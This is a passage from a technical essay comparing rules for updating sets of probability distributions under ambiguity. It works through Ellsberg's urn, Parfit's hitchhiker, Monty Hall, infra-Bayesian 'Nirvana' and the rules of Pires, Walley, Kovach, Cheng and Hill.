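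On Ellsberg's urn, the rule removes the ambiguity altogether. If the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the lower probability of that event is 7/12, while the lower probabilities of black and red are 1/3 and 1/4. The updated values are

black: (1/3) / (7/12) = 4/7

red: (1/4) / (7/12) = 3/7

They add up to 1, as ordinary probabilities do. The conditional probability of red is still 3/7 under one of the agent's extreme distributions and 5/9 under the other. But the distribution with the most yellow, which made "not yellow" least likely, gives the lowest expectation to every option that pays 0 on yellow. The agent therefore behaves as if it held only that distribution.

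### When zero is the right value

The main attraction of g = 0 is its resemblance to ordinary conditioning. The agent updates each distribution by Bayes' rule, except that it divides by the lowest likelihood in the set instead of the distribution's own. If the measures start without offsets, updating never adds any, so the agent doesn't have to store offsets.

Besides being convenient, g = 0 is correct when the excluded outcomes are as bad as possible. Appel's example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a traveller is stranded in a desert. A driver who is good at predicting people will take the traveller to the city only if he expects to be paid on arrival. The traveller has reached the city and must decide whether to pay. Appel assigns a utility of 0 to dying in the desert, 0.4 to surviving and paying, and 0.5 to surviving and keeping the money. A traveller who would pay had a 99 per cent chance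 of rescue, and one who would not had a 1 per cent chance.

The excluded outcome is death, so an outside value of 0 describes it accurately. Paying is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and keeping the money is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the traveller pays. If the traveller compared only the conditional values, keeping the money would come out ahead, by 0.5 to 0.4. The likelihoods matter because they depend on what the traveller would do. Each choice has a single distribution, so the worst-case rule has no effect.

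In the running example, g = 0 is correct if the agent would have received nothing had E not happened. In that case, any plan was worth at most 0.01 under B, because B made it unlikely that the agent would get to choose at all. B was a real worst case, and planning to choose f1 raised the guaranteed utility from 0.004 to 0.009. The plan to choose f1 also stays ahead if the excluded outcomes have any other constant utility k below about 0.298.

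One could still reasonably object that the agent gives up 0.25 under A to gain 0.005 under B. This is an objection to the worst-case rule, under which any increase in the minimum justifies any loss elsewhere. Changing g would hide the problem by misdescribing what the agent stood to receive.

Most observations exclude outcomes that are not especially bad. A traveller who learns that the train is on time has not escaped the worst possible outcome, and an agent that sees a coin land tails would not have lost everything on heads. In such cases, setting g = 0 means that the less probability a distribution gave the evidence, the more likely it is to determine what the agent does next.

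As explained earlier, the rule also fails when the lower probability of E is 0. An agent that knows nothing about the odds holds every distribution over the outcomes, so for any event that is not certain, at least one of its distributions gives that event probability 0. With g = 0, this agent cannot update on any informative observation.

An obvious repair is to drop the distributions that gave E probability 0 before dividing, as Pires does when she applies Bayes' rule to each member of a set. With g = 0, however, this makes the agent's choice change abruptly when a distribution's probability for E reaches 0. Suppose the running example also includes a distribution D, under which f1 has a conditional value of 0.5 and f2 has 0.6. If D gave E a probability of one in a million, or even one in a billion, D governs both options and the agent picks f2 by 0.6 to 0.5. If that probability was exactly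 0, the agent drops D, B governs again, and the agent picks f1 by 0.9 to 0.4.

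## Giving excluded outcomes the best possible utility

At g = 1, every excluded outcome has the best utility on the scale. So if a distribution gave E a low probability, every option has an expected utility close to 1 under it, whatever the agent does in E. Such a distribution rarely gives an option its lowest expected utility, so the choice usually depends on the distributions that gave E a high probability.

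### The formula and the running example

Setting k to 1 in the identity for a constant outside value makes the option f worth, under a distribution p,

1 − p(E) × (1 − conditional value of f under p)

The bracketed term is the option's shortfall, which is how far its conditional value falls below the best possible utility. The governing distribution is the one with the largest product of likelihood and shortfall.

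A payoff of 0 on E has a shortfall of 1 under every distribution, so its worst-case value is 1 minus the upper probability of E. The gap at g = 1 is the upper probability, as shown earlier, so the complete update gives

updated value of f = 1 − max over p in C of [p(E) / upper probability of E] × (1 − conditional value of f under p)

The ratio in square brackets is 1 for the distributions that gave E the highest likelihood and smaller for all others. In the running example it is 1 for A and 0.02 for B, so

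value of f1 = 1 − max(1 × 0.7, 0.02 × 0.1) = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3

value of f2 = 1 − max(1 × 0.2, 0.02 × 0.6) = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

The agent picks f2, and A governs both options. B can govern an option only if A gives that option a conditional value above 0.98. After a second, independent observation with the same two likelihoods, the threshold rises to 0.9996. More evidence for A therefore makes it harder for B to govern an option, whereas at g = 0 it made it easier.

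The agent that saw ten tails in a row now bets on tails, which is worth 0.9 to it, against 0.1 for heads.

### The disappointment reading

Sometimes g = 1 describes the excluded outcomes accurately. Suppose a patient is waiting for the result of a test for a disease. E is the event that the test finds the disease, f1 and f2 are treatments for it, and a clear result means full health. Before the result arrives, a plan to take f1 if E occurs guarantees 0.65, and a plan to take f2 if E occurs guarantees 0.9. Both guarantees come from A, because under B the patient is almost certainly healthy.

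Gilboa and Schmeidler defended the best-outcome rule more generally. In Pires's account of their argument, the agent assumes that the best possible outcome would have happened if E had not, so it is disappointed that E occurred. They considered this a pessimistic way to update, and therefore suited to an agent already pessimistic about ambiguity. The worst-outcome rule, which Gilboa had used for capacities in 1989, is optimistic in the same sense, because its agent assumes that the worst possible outcome would have happened if E had not.

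This defends the rule as an attitude, but the attitude can conflict with the facts. A patient who follows the rule and gets a clear test result must assume that having the disease would have brought the best possible outcome. An agent that follows the rule is disappointed by every result, even though at least one result must usually be better than another.

The rule can also make the agent abandon a good plan. In the version of Ellsberg's urn where yellow pays 0, the agent's best plan was to bet on black if the ball was not yellow. But when the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it uses the best-outcome rule to value black at 4/9 and red at 5/9, so it bets on red.

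### Maximum likelihood and Dempster–Shafer

Those two values are also the conditional probabilities of black and red under one distribution in the set, the one that gave yellow the lowest probability and so gave "not yellow" the highest, 3/4. Maximum-likelihood updating gives the same values, because it keeps only the distributions that gave the event the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to them.

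Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that this agreement holds for every agent whose preferences fit both the worst-case rule over a set of distributions and the Choquet integral with a capacity. They suggested that the result could provide a foundation for classical statistics, where maximum likelihood is a standard method.

The two theories overlap when the capacity v is convex, which means that for any events A and B

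v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B)

The matching set contains every distribution that gives each event a probability at least as large as its capacity. The urn's lower probability is convex, and its matching set is the urn's set of distributions.

For agents of this kind, the best-outcome rule is also the conditioning rule of Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. To derive the formula, take a bet that pays 1 on A, and let it also pay 1 outside E. It then pays on the event "(A and E) or not E". A payoff of 0 on E pays only on "not E". Rescaling gives

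updated v(A) = [v((A and E) or not E) − v(not E)] / [1 − v(not E)]

The formula is simpler for upper probabilities. The updated upper probability of A is the upper probability of "A and E" divided by the upper probability of E. The worst-outcome rule does the same division with lower probabilities.

Dempster–Shafer theory represents evidence by masses, which can belong to a group of outcomes without being divided among them. In the urn, black has a mass of 1/3, red has 1/4, yellow has 1/4, and the remaining 1/6 belongs to "red or yellow". When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it drops yellow's own mass and moves the undivided 1/6 to red. Red now has 5/12 and black has 1/3, and dividing both by their total of 3/4 again gives 5/9 for red and 4/9 for black. Moving all of the 1/6 to red amounts to choosing the distribution that made "not yellow" most likely.

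### Why the three rules agree

The proof uses the events on which an option pays at least t. We set the payoff outside E to 1 and lower t gradually from 1 to 0. This gives a chain of events in which each contains the one before it. They all contain "not E", because the option pays the maximum there. If "not E" is not already the first event in the chain, we can add it at the start.

When a capacity is convex, at least one distribution in the matching set gives every event in such a chain its lowest possible probability at the same time. Such a distribution gives the first event a probability equal to its capacity, and gives each newly added part the resulting increase in capacity. For the bet on black, the chain starts with yellow, which gets its capacity of 1/4. Adding black raises the capacity to 7/12, so black gets 1/3. Adding red raises it to 1, so red gets 5/12.

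This distribution gives the filled-in option its lowest expected utility, because when utilities lie between 0 and 1, expected utility is the integral over t from 0 to 1 of the probability that the option has utility at least t. It also gives "not E" its lowest probability and therefore E its highest.

So every option has a worst case among the maximum-likelihood distributions. These all gave E the same likelihood, so the outside value adds the same amount under each of them and cancels. This leaves the lowest conditional value among them, which is the value that maximum-likelihood updating gives. With g = 0, the chain lies inside E and ends with E itself, so the same argument leads to the distributions that gave E the lowest likelihood.

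### The Monty Hall problem

Agreement with two established methods doesn't guarantee a sensible choice. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that does not hide it. The contestant may then switch to the remaining closed door. If the car is behind door 1, the host can open door 2 or door 3. He opens door 3 with probability q, and the contestant knows nothing about how he chooses.

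The host opens door 3, which had a likelihood of (1 + q)/3. Given this, the probability that the car is behind door 1 is q/(1 + q). This is never more than 1/2, so switching is at least as good as staying under every distribution, and better unless q = 1.

Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only q = 1, because that value makes the host's action most likely. Staying and switching then both have value 1/2. The best-outcome rule gives the same tie because the agent's capacity is convex here. But before the host acted, the contestant's plan to switch had a 2/3 probability of winning and a plan to stay had a 1/3 probability, whatever q was.

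The same thing happens if the host opens door 2. So the contestant gives door 1 a probability of 1/3 at first, and knows this will become 1/2 whichever door the host opens. Someone could exploit this by buying from the contestant, for 0.4, a ticket that pays 1 if the car is behind door 1, and selling it back for 0.45 after the host opens a door. The contestant would accept both trades and lose 0.05 wherever the car was.

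When the outside value is reversed, so that g = 0, the distribution with q = 0 determines the result, and the agent becomes certain that the car is not behind door 1. Under Dempster's rule, the same observation raised the probability of door 1 from 1/3 to 1/2. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), a statistical comparison of update rules, shows a related conflict between Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule, which is the statistical name for the g = 0 formula. An observation can widen a range of probabilities under one rule and narrow it under the other.

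### Sets for which the match fails

The best-outcome rule and maximum-likelihood updating can disagree when the set of distributions does not come from a convex capacity. For example, the set might contain two distributions, P and Q, and their mixtures. The option f has utility 1 if the agent wins and 0 if it loses.

| | Win | Lose | Outside E | Likelihood of E | Conditional value of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
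| Distribution P | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Distribution Q | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Maximum-likelihood updating discards Q and values f at 0.8. At g = 1, the shortfall is 0.2 under P and 0.8 under Q, and Q's ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The updated value is 1 − max(1 × 0.2, 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36, and Q determines it despite being the less likely distribution. An agent choosing between f and a guaranteed payoff of 0.5 would take the guaranteed payoff under the best-outcome rule but f under maximum-likelihood updating.

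The chain argument fails because P gives "not E" its lowest probability, 0.5, while Q gives "win or not E" its lowest probability, 0.68. A distribution with both of these probabilities would give a win 0.18, a loss 0.32 and the excluded outcomes 0.5. The set contains no such distribution. If it did, that distribution would have the same likelihood as P and a conditional value of 0.18/0.5 = 0.36, which is the value the best-outcome rule gives. Dempster's formula also gives 0.36, because its derivation for simple bets works with any set. Only maximum-likelihood updating gives a different value.

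### Outside values above the scale

A larger outside value makes the agent less willing to use Q. Suppose the agent credits the excluded outcomes with a constant k of 1 or more, so that they can be better than anything available in E. For such a k, the gap is still the upper probability of E. If r is a distribution's likelihood divided by the highest likelihood in the set, its updated value for an option is

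r × (conditional value) + (1 − r) × k

The option's updated value is the lowest of these figures. Maximum-likelihood distributions have r = 1, so k doesn't affect their figures. For every other distribution, the figure rises steadily with k. Q's figure is 0.16 + 0.2k, which reaches P's figure of 0.8 at k = 3.2. The updated value of f therefore rises with Q's figure until k = 3.2 and stays at 0.8 for any larger k.

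For any finite k, the formula shows that a distribution cannot govern any option once (1 − r) × k is more than 1, because its figure is then above every possible utility in E. At k = 10, this removes every distribution with less than 90 per cent of the highest likelihood. At k = 1, it removes only those that ruled out E. A distribution with a likelihood very close to the maximum can remain even when k is very large, so the best-outcome rule becomes maximum-likelihood updating for all sets only as k grows without limit. For values of k in between, the agent keeps some of the less likely distributions, as other rules do by setting an explicit threshold.

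### Gradual learning and sudden certainty

The agent also learns at different speeds under the two rules. The earlier agent holds two biased coins and all their mixtures, so it has no information about which coin it faces. Suppose it bets on which coin it is after seeing a single tail, which was nine times as likely under the tails-biased coin.

After one toss lands tails, maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the distribution that assigns probability 1 to the tails-biased coin, so it values a bet on that coin at 1. The best-outcome rule values the same bet at 1 − 1/9 = 8/9 after one tail and at 80/81 after two, and the value approaches 1 as the tails accumulate.

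If the next three tosses are heads, the whole series of four is 81 times as likely under the heads-biased coin. But an agent that applied maximum-likelihood updating after each toss discarded that coin after the first toss and can't recover it. If it had updated once on all four tosses, it would have kept the heads-biased coin and discarded the other. The best-outcome rule avoids this dependence on timing because the agent stores both coins with their weights and offsets. It values a bet on the heads-biased coin at 80/81 whether it updates after each toss or once at the end.

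Several updating rules are known to have difficulty when the agent starts with no information. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* shows that the Geometric rule and full Bayesian updating cannot learn from such a start, however strong the data. *Updating confidence in beliefs* (Hill, 2022) argues that maximum-likelihood updating also has problems with complete ignorance, and proposes a rule under which the agent keeps the conditional beliefs it is more confident in and gives up the others.

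Some economists use maximum likelihood without the worst-case rule. In *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, an agent first ranks its options using a single benchmark distribution. It also has a set of plausible alternatives, which it uses only for updating. When news arrives, the agent uses maximum likelihood to revise the benchmark within that set, keeping its behaviour as dynamically consistent as possible, and then applies Bayes' rule.

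### The Nirvana trick

Kosoy and Appel also use the best possible utility to represent environments that react to the agent's policy, its complete plan for what to do in every situation. Their basic hypotheses are sets of environments that respond only to actions. To describe a predictor such as the one in Newcomb's problem, they include one environment for each policy, with the prediction fixed to match that policy.

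In some environments, the agent can contradict a prediction of its policy and earn a very high reward, called Nirvana. The worst-case rule therefore rules out those environments and evaluates each policy in the environment that predicted it correctly. The best-outcome rule removes poorly fitting distributions in the same way, but it gives the high utility to outcomes that an observation has excluded rather than to outcomes that contradict a prediction.

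The size of the reward matters, as the size of k did. Appel tested this on Parfit's hitchhiker, using the same utilities and probabilities as before, with N as the utility of Nirvana.

| | Driver predicted payment | Driver predicted no payment |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller pays | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.01 × N |
| Traveller keeps the money | 0.99 × N | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 |

With N = 100, the worst cases are 0.396 for paying and 0.005 for keeping the money, as in the direct calculation. With N = 1, the worst case for paying drops to 0.01. The traveller still pays, but the decision now depends on an environment that should have been irrelevant. A traveller who pays contradicts the "no payment" prediction only by reaching the city, which happens 1 per cent of the time in that environment, so the expected reward for contradicting it is tiny. Appel warned that similar problems can make the agent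 choose wrongly.

The version with a maximal reward of 1 therefore represents a problem well only if an agent whose policy was mispredicted has a good chance of proving the prediction wrong. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the agent always gets to choose. Counterfactual mugging also meets it. In that problem, a predictor tosses a fair coin, asks for money on one side, and pays on the other side only if the agent would have handed the money over, so a mispredicted agent has an even chance of being asked. Parfit's hitchhiker does not meet the condition, and neither does the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where an agent may never see the full box that would let it contradict the prediction.

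With an infinite reward, any positive chance of a contradiction is enough, so this version can represent more problems. It still fails if the driver is perfectly accurate, because he never brings a traveller to the city after predicting "no payment", so nothing the traveller does there can contradict that prediction. Kosoy and Appel can represent this problem directly, by mapping each policy to its possible results, but cannot translate it into environments that respond only to actions.

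The infinite-reward version also restricts the agent to deterministic policies. An agent that randomizes contradicts every fixed prediction with some probability, and any positive probability of an infinite reward makes the expected reward infinite. Kosoy and Appel consider the maximal-reward version more elegant and more closely connected to learning theory, though it covers fewer problems.

### A large offset does not give a distribution more influence

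*Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, a blog post that explains the update with high-school mathematics, reaches a different conclusion about g = 1. In its example, a person looks for a smartphone in the dark, with two bell-shaped distributions for where it might be and a blinking red light as evidence. According to the post, g = 0 gives something close to Bayes' rule, while g = 1 strongly increases the mass of the distribution that explained the light badly. The post interprets this as extreme caution, in which the person never gives up the alternative location and starts the search again at the slightest sign of trouble.

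The post is right that the poorly predicting distribution gets a large offset at g = 1, such as B's 0.98 in the running example. This offset raises the value of every option equally, so every option's value under B is between 0.98 and 1, and the worst-case rule almost always uses A's lower value. The post mistakenly adds the offset to the distribution's curve, as if it were more probability for the phone's possible locations.

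The post reverses the effects of the two constants. The poorly predicting distribution determined the worst case at g = 0, the setting that looks like Bayes' rule when the curves are plotted. The post never computes the value of an option, which would have shown the difference. The constant g measures how good the outcomes that the evidence made unlikely would have been, and a distribution that gave good outcomes high probability is unlikely to be the worst case. The post instead describes g as how much the agent cares about those outcomes, which makes g = 1 sound cautious.

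Setting g = 1 also doesn't make the agent abandon its conclusions after one surprising observation. Suppose the agent with two coins sees a head after ten tails. The head raises the heads-biased coin's weight from about one part in 3.5 billion of the other coin's weight to about one part in 387 million, so the agent continues to bet on tails.

One version of the post has a separate mistake in a footnote, which states that the divisor in the rescaling step is the same for g = 0 and g = 1. At g = 0, the divisor is the smallest likelihood in the set. At g = 1, it is 1 − min(1 − p(E)), which the footnote wrongly simplifies to the smallest likelihood. 1 − p(E) is smallest where p(E) is largest, so the expression equals the largest likelihood. The two divisors are equal only if every distribution gave the observation the same likelihood.

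In the running example, the correct divisor at g = 1 is 0.5, and the footnote's divisor would be 0.01. Dividing by 0.01 would turn A into (50 × A given E, 0) and B into (1 × B given E, 49), so a payoff of 1 throughout E would be worth 50. Because every value would be too large by the same factor of 50, the ranking of f1 and f2 would not change, but B's offset would look very large.

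## Updating every distribution by Bayes' rule, and the rules in between

Because full Bayesian updating keeps every distribution, an option's value after the update is its lowest conditional value. In the running example this is min(0.3, 0.9) = 0.3 for f1 and min(0.8, 0.4) = 0.4 for f2, so the agent picks f2. The calculation does not use the likelihoods, 0.5 and 0.01.

The rule gives the same result as assigning the excluded outcomes a value that differs from one option to the next, even though no such value appears in the calculation.

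### The option's own value outside E

Under the identity for a constant outside value, an option is worth k plus the minimum of p(E) × (conditional value − k). Suppose we set k equal to the option's own lowest conditional value. No conditional value is then below k, so no product is negative, and the distribution with the lowest conditional value gives a product of exactly zero. The minimum is therefore zero, and the filled-in option is worth k:

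f1 with k = 0.3: 0.3 + min[0.5 × 0, 0.01 × 0.6] = 0.3

f2 with k = 0.4: 0.4 + min[0.5 × 0.4, 0.01 × 0] = 0.4

The likelihoods don't affect the result because the relevant one multiplies a difference of zero. If B had given E a probability of one in a million, the second line would still give 0.4.

If every distribution gives E positive probability, no other constant has this property. With a higher k, at least one product is negative, so the filled-in option is worth less than k. With a lower k, every product is positive, so it is worth more. We can therefore find an option's lowest conditional value by trial. For f2, k = 0.5 is too high because the filled-in option is worth 0.499, and k = 0.2 is too low because it is worth 0.202. Pires notes that statisticians use this method, which Michael Lavine introduced in 1991, for large sets of distributions. With k fixed, the quantity to minimize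 is linear in the distribution, so it is easier to minimize over a set than a conditional expectation, which is not linear.

An agent that follows the best-outcome rule is disappointed to learn E, and one that follows the worst-outcome rule is relieved. An agent that assigns the option's own value to outcomes outside E is neither. But under this rule, the agent values the same excluded outcomes at 0.3 when it evaluates f1 and at 0.4 when it evaluates f2. They cannot have been worth both, so we cannot defend the rule as a description of what the agent stood to receive, though we could defend g = 0 that way for the hitchhiker.

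### Sweeping a fixed k from 0 to 1

The following table gives the values of f1 and f2 for a fixed k, before rescaling. The letter in brackets is the governing distribution.

| k | Value of f1 | Value of f2 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 (B) | 0.004 (B) | f1 |
| 0.2 | 0.207 (B) | 0.202 (B) | f1 |
| 0.29 | 0.295 (A) | 0.291 (B) | f1 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 (A) | 0.301 (B) | f2 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 (A) | 0.499 (B) | f2 |
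| 0.8 | 0.550 (A) | 0.796 (B) | f2 |
| 1 | 0.650 (A) | 0.900 (A) | f2 |

Below k = 0.288, B determines the value of both options, and f1 leads by 0.005, as it does under B alone. Above k = 0.808, A determines both values, and f2 leads by 0.25, as it does under A alone. In between, A determines the value of f1 and B that of f2. In this range, f1 gains 0.5 per unit of k and f2 gains 0.99, so f2 overtakes f1 at k = 0.146/0.49, or about 0.298.

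Full Bayesian updating also evaluates f1 with A and f2 with B, and it agrees with every fixed k between 0.3 and 0.4. The same agreement holds for any two options when k lies between their lowest conditional values, because the option with the lower value is then worth less than k and the other is worth more.

With more options, a single constant may not be enough. Suppose f3 has a conditional value of 0.36 under A and 0.9 under B. Full Bayesian updating ranks f2 above f3, by 0.4 to 0.36. But k = 0.35 reverses the ranking, with f3 worth 0.355 and f2 worth 0.3505. Raising k to 0.38 corrects this pair but puts some other pair in the wrong order. In the running example, no fixed k ranks every possible option as full Bayesian updating does.

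### Pires's axiom and theorem

Pires derived full Bayesian updating from an axiom that links the agent's preferences before and after the observation. If the agent is indifferent between f and a constant payoff y after learning E, then before learning E it must have been indifferent between y for certain and the option that pays f on E and y outside E. For f2, y is 0.4, and the calculation above showed that the option that pays f2 on E and 0.4 outside E was worth 0.4.

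Her theorem assumes that the agent uses the worst-case rule with the same utilities before and after it learns E, and ignores payoffs outside E afterwards. If its later set contains exactly the distributions that Bayes' rule produces from its earlier set, the axiom holds. The converse also holds if every distribution in the earlier set gives E positive probability.

The running example shows why the converse holds. Suppose the agent drops B and its mixtures after learning E, so that it values f2 at 0.8. The axiom then requires f2 with 0.8 outside E to have been worth 0.8 beforehand. But under B it was worth 0.8 + 0.01 × (0.4 − 0.8) = 0.796, so the agent has violated the axiom. Suppose instead that the agent keeps both distributions and adds a new one that gives f2 a conditional value of 0.2. It then values f2 at 0.2 after learning E, but f2 with 0.2 outside E was worth 0.202 beforehand, which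 also violates the axiom. The general proof uses a separation theorem, by which any distribution outside a closed convex set gives some option a lower expected utility than every member of the set does.

The second half of this argument depends on the condition on probabilities. Suppose the earlier set also includes distribution C, which gives E probability 0. Under C, f2 with 0.2 outside E is worth exactly 0.2, so its worst-case value is 0.2 and the agent can add the new distribution without violating the axiom. Pires shows that in such cases the axiom guarantees only that the later set includes every updated distribution, so the agent's earlier preferences no longer determine its later ones.

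Other update rules have axioms of the same form. Cheng (2021), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, starts from the principle that if an agent is indifferent between f and a constant payoff x after learning E, it was also indifferent between them beforehand when both gave the same h outside E. An agent that follows the worst-case rule generally cannot satisfy this for every h, so each update rule satisfies it for a particular h. Pires's axiom sets h to x, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's sets it to the best outcome. Cheng characterizes maximum-likelihood updating by an h that is good enough for the option and event in question, which may require h to be better than anything available in E.

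### The generalized Bayes rule

Peter Walley reached the same equation in his 1991 theory of imprecise probability, which describes beliefs by the prices an agent would pay. The agent's lower prevision for an option f is the highest price it would pay for f, and this equals the lowest expected utility of f over its set. To define a conditional price, Walley considers a purchase that the parties call off unless E happens. The agent pays μ for f, and if E does not happen it gets μ back. Its net gain is f − μ on E and zero outside E, so the highest acceptable price satisfies

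min over p in C of p(E) × (conditional value of f under p − μ) = 0

This equation is the generalized Bayes rule. It is also the condition that f is worth μ when the excluded outcomes have the value μ, so the refund serves as the outside value. According to *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, the equation has a unique solution when the lower probability of E is positive, namely the lowest conditional value that Bayes' rule gives.

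If the set includes C, the product is zero under C for every μ, and any price from 0 to 0.3 solves the equation for f1. Dropping C gives the largest solution, 0.3. The most cautious choice, which Walley's theory calls the natural extension, is the smallest price consistent with the agent's other prices. *2-coherent and 2-convex Conditional Lower Previsions* (2016) shows that the generalized Bayes rule still holds under weaker standards of consistency, but its equation may then have more than one solution even if E has a positive lower probability.

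The equation gives the price of a deal that the agent makes before it learns anything, so using the result as an update takes a further assumption. *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) distinguishes the price the agent would pay for f if the purchase is called off unless E happens from the price at which it is now disposed to buy f after learning E and nothing else. Walley's updating principle states that the two prices should be equal. One can accept the equation for called-off deals and still question this principle, because those deals include a refund if E does not happen. The hitchhiker who reaches the city has escaped death, and he would have received no refund had he died in the desert.

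### Distributions that the evidence has nearly refuted

The standing objection to full Bayesian updating is that it ignores how well each distribution predicted the evidence. If f2 in the running example had a conditional value of 0.2 under B instead of 0.4, the agent would pick f1, because its worst-case value is 0.3 and f2's is 0.2. The agent would then give up 0.5 under A to gain 0.7 under B, even if B had given the observation a probability of one in a billion.

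*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2015) illustrates the objection with Kate, who is saving for retirement and consults three experts about whether the economy will grow, stay constant or shrink. News of rising unemployment then rules out growth. The first expert had put the probability of no growth at 5/12, the second at 10/12 and the third at 11/12. With full Bayesian updating, Kate relies on the first expert as much as on the third. With maximum-likelihood updating, she relies only on the third, even though the second's forecast was almost as good.

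An agent that starts with no information learns nothing under full Bayesian updating. For the agent with two biased coins, one distribution gives the heads-biased coin probability 1, and under it the next toss still lands heads with probability 0.9 after ten tails in a row. A bet on tails is therefore still worth 0.1, as is a bet on heads. Hill describes a venture capitalist who knows nothing about a new drug and sees it cure 75 of 100 patients in a trial. Before the trial, her probability that it cures the next patient ranges from 0 to 1, and full Bayesian updating leaves that range unchanged. Maximum-likelihood updating shrinks it at once to exactly 0.75.

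Both failures depend on distributions that are certain of one hypothesis, because no evidence can change that certainty. If the agent with two coins considers only prior weights between 1 and 99 per cent for the heads-biased coin, then after ten tails every distribution in its set gives that coin a probability below three in 100 million, and a bet on tails is worth almost 0.9. So an agent that uses full Bayesian updating can learn, but not if it starts with no information and therefore includes the extreme distributions.

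Pires accepts that the rule can look extreme because it keeps distributions that gave the event a very small probability. She replies that an agent with worst-case preferences is likely to be conservative, and would reject a distribution only if it was sure that the distribution could not be the true one. This is coherent if the set contains every distribution the agent has not ruled out, since an improbable observation does not strictly rule any out. But requiring certainty means that an act's value can jump. In the original example, f2 is worth 0.4 if B gave E any positive probability, and 0.8 if that probability was zero. Hill argues that the rule confuses learning with attitude to ambiguity, because it makes the agent demand the greatest possible confidence in its beliefs for even the most trivial decision.

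Cheng shows that theoretical results in economics can depend on this feature. In a model by Beauchêne, Li and Li (2019), a sender designs a signal about a state that is equally likely to be low or high. A receiver, who wants to match the state, then takes a low, middle or high action, which gives the sender a payoff of −1, 0 or 1 respectively. With a single signalling device whose probabilities are known, the sender can earn at most 0.5. By leaving it unknown which of two devices produces the signal, the sender can earn almost 2/3 from a receiver who uses full Bayesian updating.

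The scheme relies on a signal after which the high state has probability 0 under one device and 1/4 under the other. The 1/4 probability is just enough to make a cautious receiver take the middle action instead of the low one. But as the sender's payoff approaches 2/3, the device that gives the 1/4 probability almost never sends that signal, while the other sends it about a third of the time. A receiver who even slightly discounts the device that was unlikely to send the signal takes the low action, and the sender gets less than 0.5. Cheng also constructs a version in which each signal is equally likely under both devices. The sender then earns 0.6, however the receiver treats unlikely distributions.

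### Dilation

Dilation means that the range of probabilities for an event widens whatever the agent observes. It happens in a special case of an example that Cheng analyses. An agent can bet on a fair coin, and an instrument reports how the coin landed. The report is correct with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent does not know which.

Before the report, heads has probability 0.5 under every distribution in the set. If the instrument reports heads, the probability of heads becomes 0.9 under one extreme distribution and 0.1 under the other. If it reports tails, the two figures swap, so the range is still 0.1 to 0.9. A bet on heads is worth 0.5 before the report and 0.1 after either report. The agent can foresee this and so would prefer to bet before the report, which is a form of time inconsistency.

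The range widens because the agent does not know whether the report is evidence for heads or for tails. Its ignorance about the instrument did not affect the bet until there was a report to interpret. The agent would be better off ignoring the report, but the rule requires it to update on everything it learns.

All the constant rules and maximum-likelihood updating share this problem with full Bayesian updating, and they too reduce the value of the bet on heads to 0.1. Each report had a probability of 0.5 under every distribution, so a constant outside value cannot change the ranking of options, and maximum-likelihood updating discards neither extreme.

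The rules give different results if the coin is slightly biased, say with a 0.6 probability of heads. Full Bayesian updating lowers the value of a bet on heads from 0.6 to about 0.14 after either report. Maximum-likelihood updating avoids this fall by discarding distributions, but it raises the value to about 0.93 after either report. A report of heads is more likely from the accurate instrument, and a report of tails is more likely from the inaccurate one, so the agent always adopts the interpretation that favours heads and becomes more confident in heads.

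### Rules between the two extremes

Several economists have proposed rules that discard some distributions but not all of those below the maximum likelihood. Cheng's relative maximum likelihood moves every distribution in the set a fraction α of the way towards the maximum-likelihood distributions, and then applies Bayes' rule. With α = 0 this is full Bayesian updating, and with α = 1 it is maximum-likelihood updating. In the running example, A survives, and B gives way to a mixture of A and B. At α = 0.1 this mixture gives E a probability of 0.059 and raises the value of f2 from 0.4 to 0.739. A small α has a large effect here because A made E so much more likely than B did. The rule corresponds to a weighted combination of two outside values, the option's own value and a constant high enough for a maximum-likelihood distribution to govern. If V(f, k) is the worst-case value before the observation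 of f on E and k outside, the updated value v solves

α × [V(f, high) − V(v, high)] + (1 − α) × [V(f, v) − v] = 0

Kovach's partial Bayesian updating keeps a distribution if its likelihood is at least a fraction ρ of the highest likelihood in the set. With ρ = 0.5, Kate drops the first expert's forecast and keeps the other two. In the running example, ρ = 0.1 removes B but keeps mixtures that gave E a probability of at least 0.05, and f2 is then worth about 0.727. Kovach's rule keeps only one direction of Pires's axiom. If f on E with x outside was at least as good as x beforehand, f must be at least as good as x after E. An option is therefore never worth less than under full Bayesian updating. The rule's choices need not lie between those of the two extreme rules, though. In one of Kovach's urns, both extremes make the agent indifferent between red and blue, but with ρ = 0.5 a bet on red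 is worth 0.3 and a bet on blue 0.25. The rule doesn't use an outside value, because which distributions it keeps depends only on likelihoods. We could calculate the outside value that reproduces the rule's result for each option, but it would vary between options. In the running example, it is about 0.733 for f2 and about 0.833 for an option worth 1 under A and 0 under B.

Hill's rule starts with several nested sets of distributions, one for each level of confidence. The larger sets commit the agent to less, so it holds those commitments with more confidence. After an observation, the agent keeps the distributions at each level that gave the observed event at least a threshold probability, which is lower at higher levels of confidence. If no distribution at a level meets the threshold, the agent gives up the beliefs specific to that level and falls back on those it held more confidently.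 It uses a larger set for decisions with higher stakes. If the agent starts with a single set and allows every threshold, the highest level of confidence gives full Bayesian updating and the lowest gives maximum-likelihood updating. In the running example, f2 would be worth 0.4 for a decision with very high stakes and 0.8 for a trivial one. The highest level corresponds to an outside value equal to the option's own value and the lowest to a very high constant, so no single outside value matches the whole rule.

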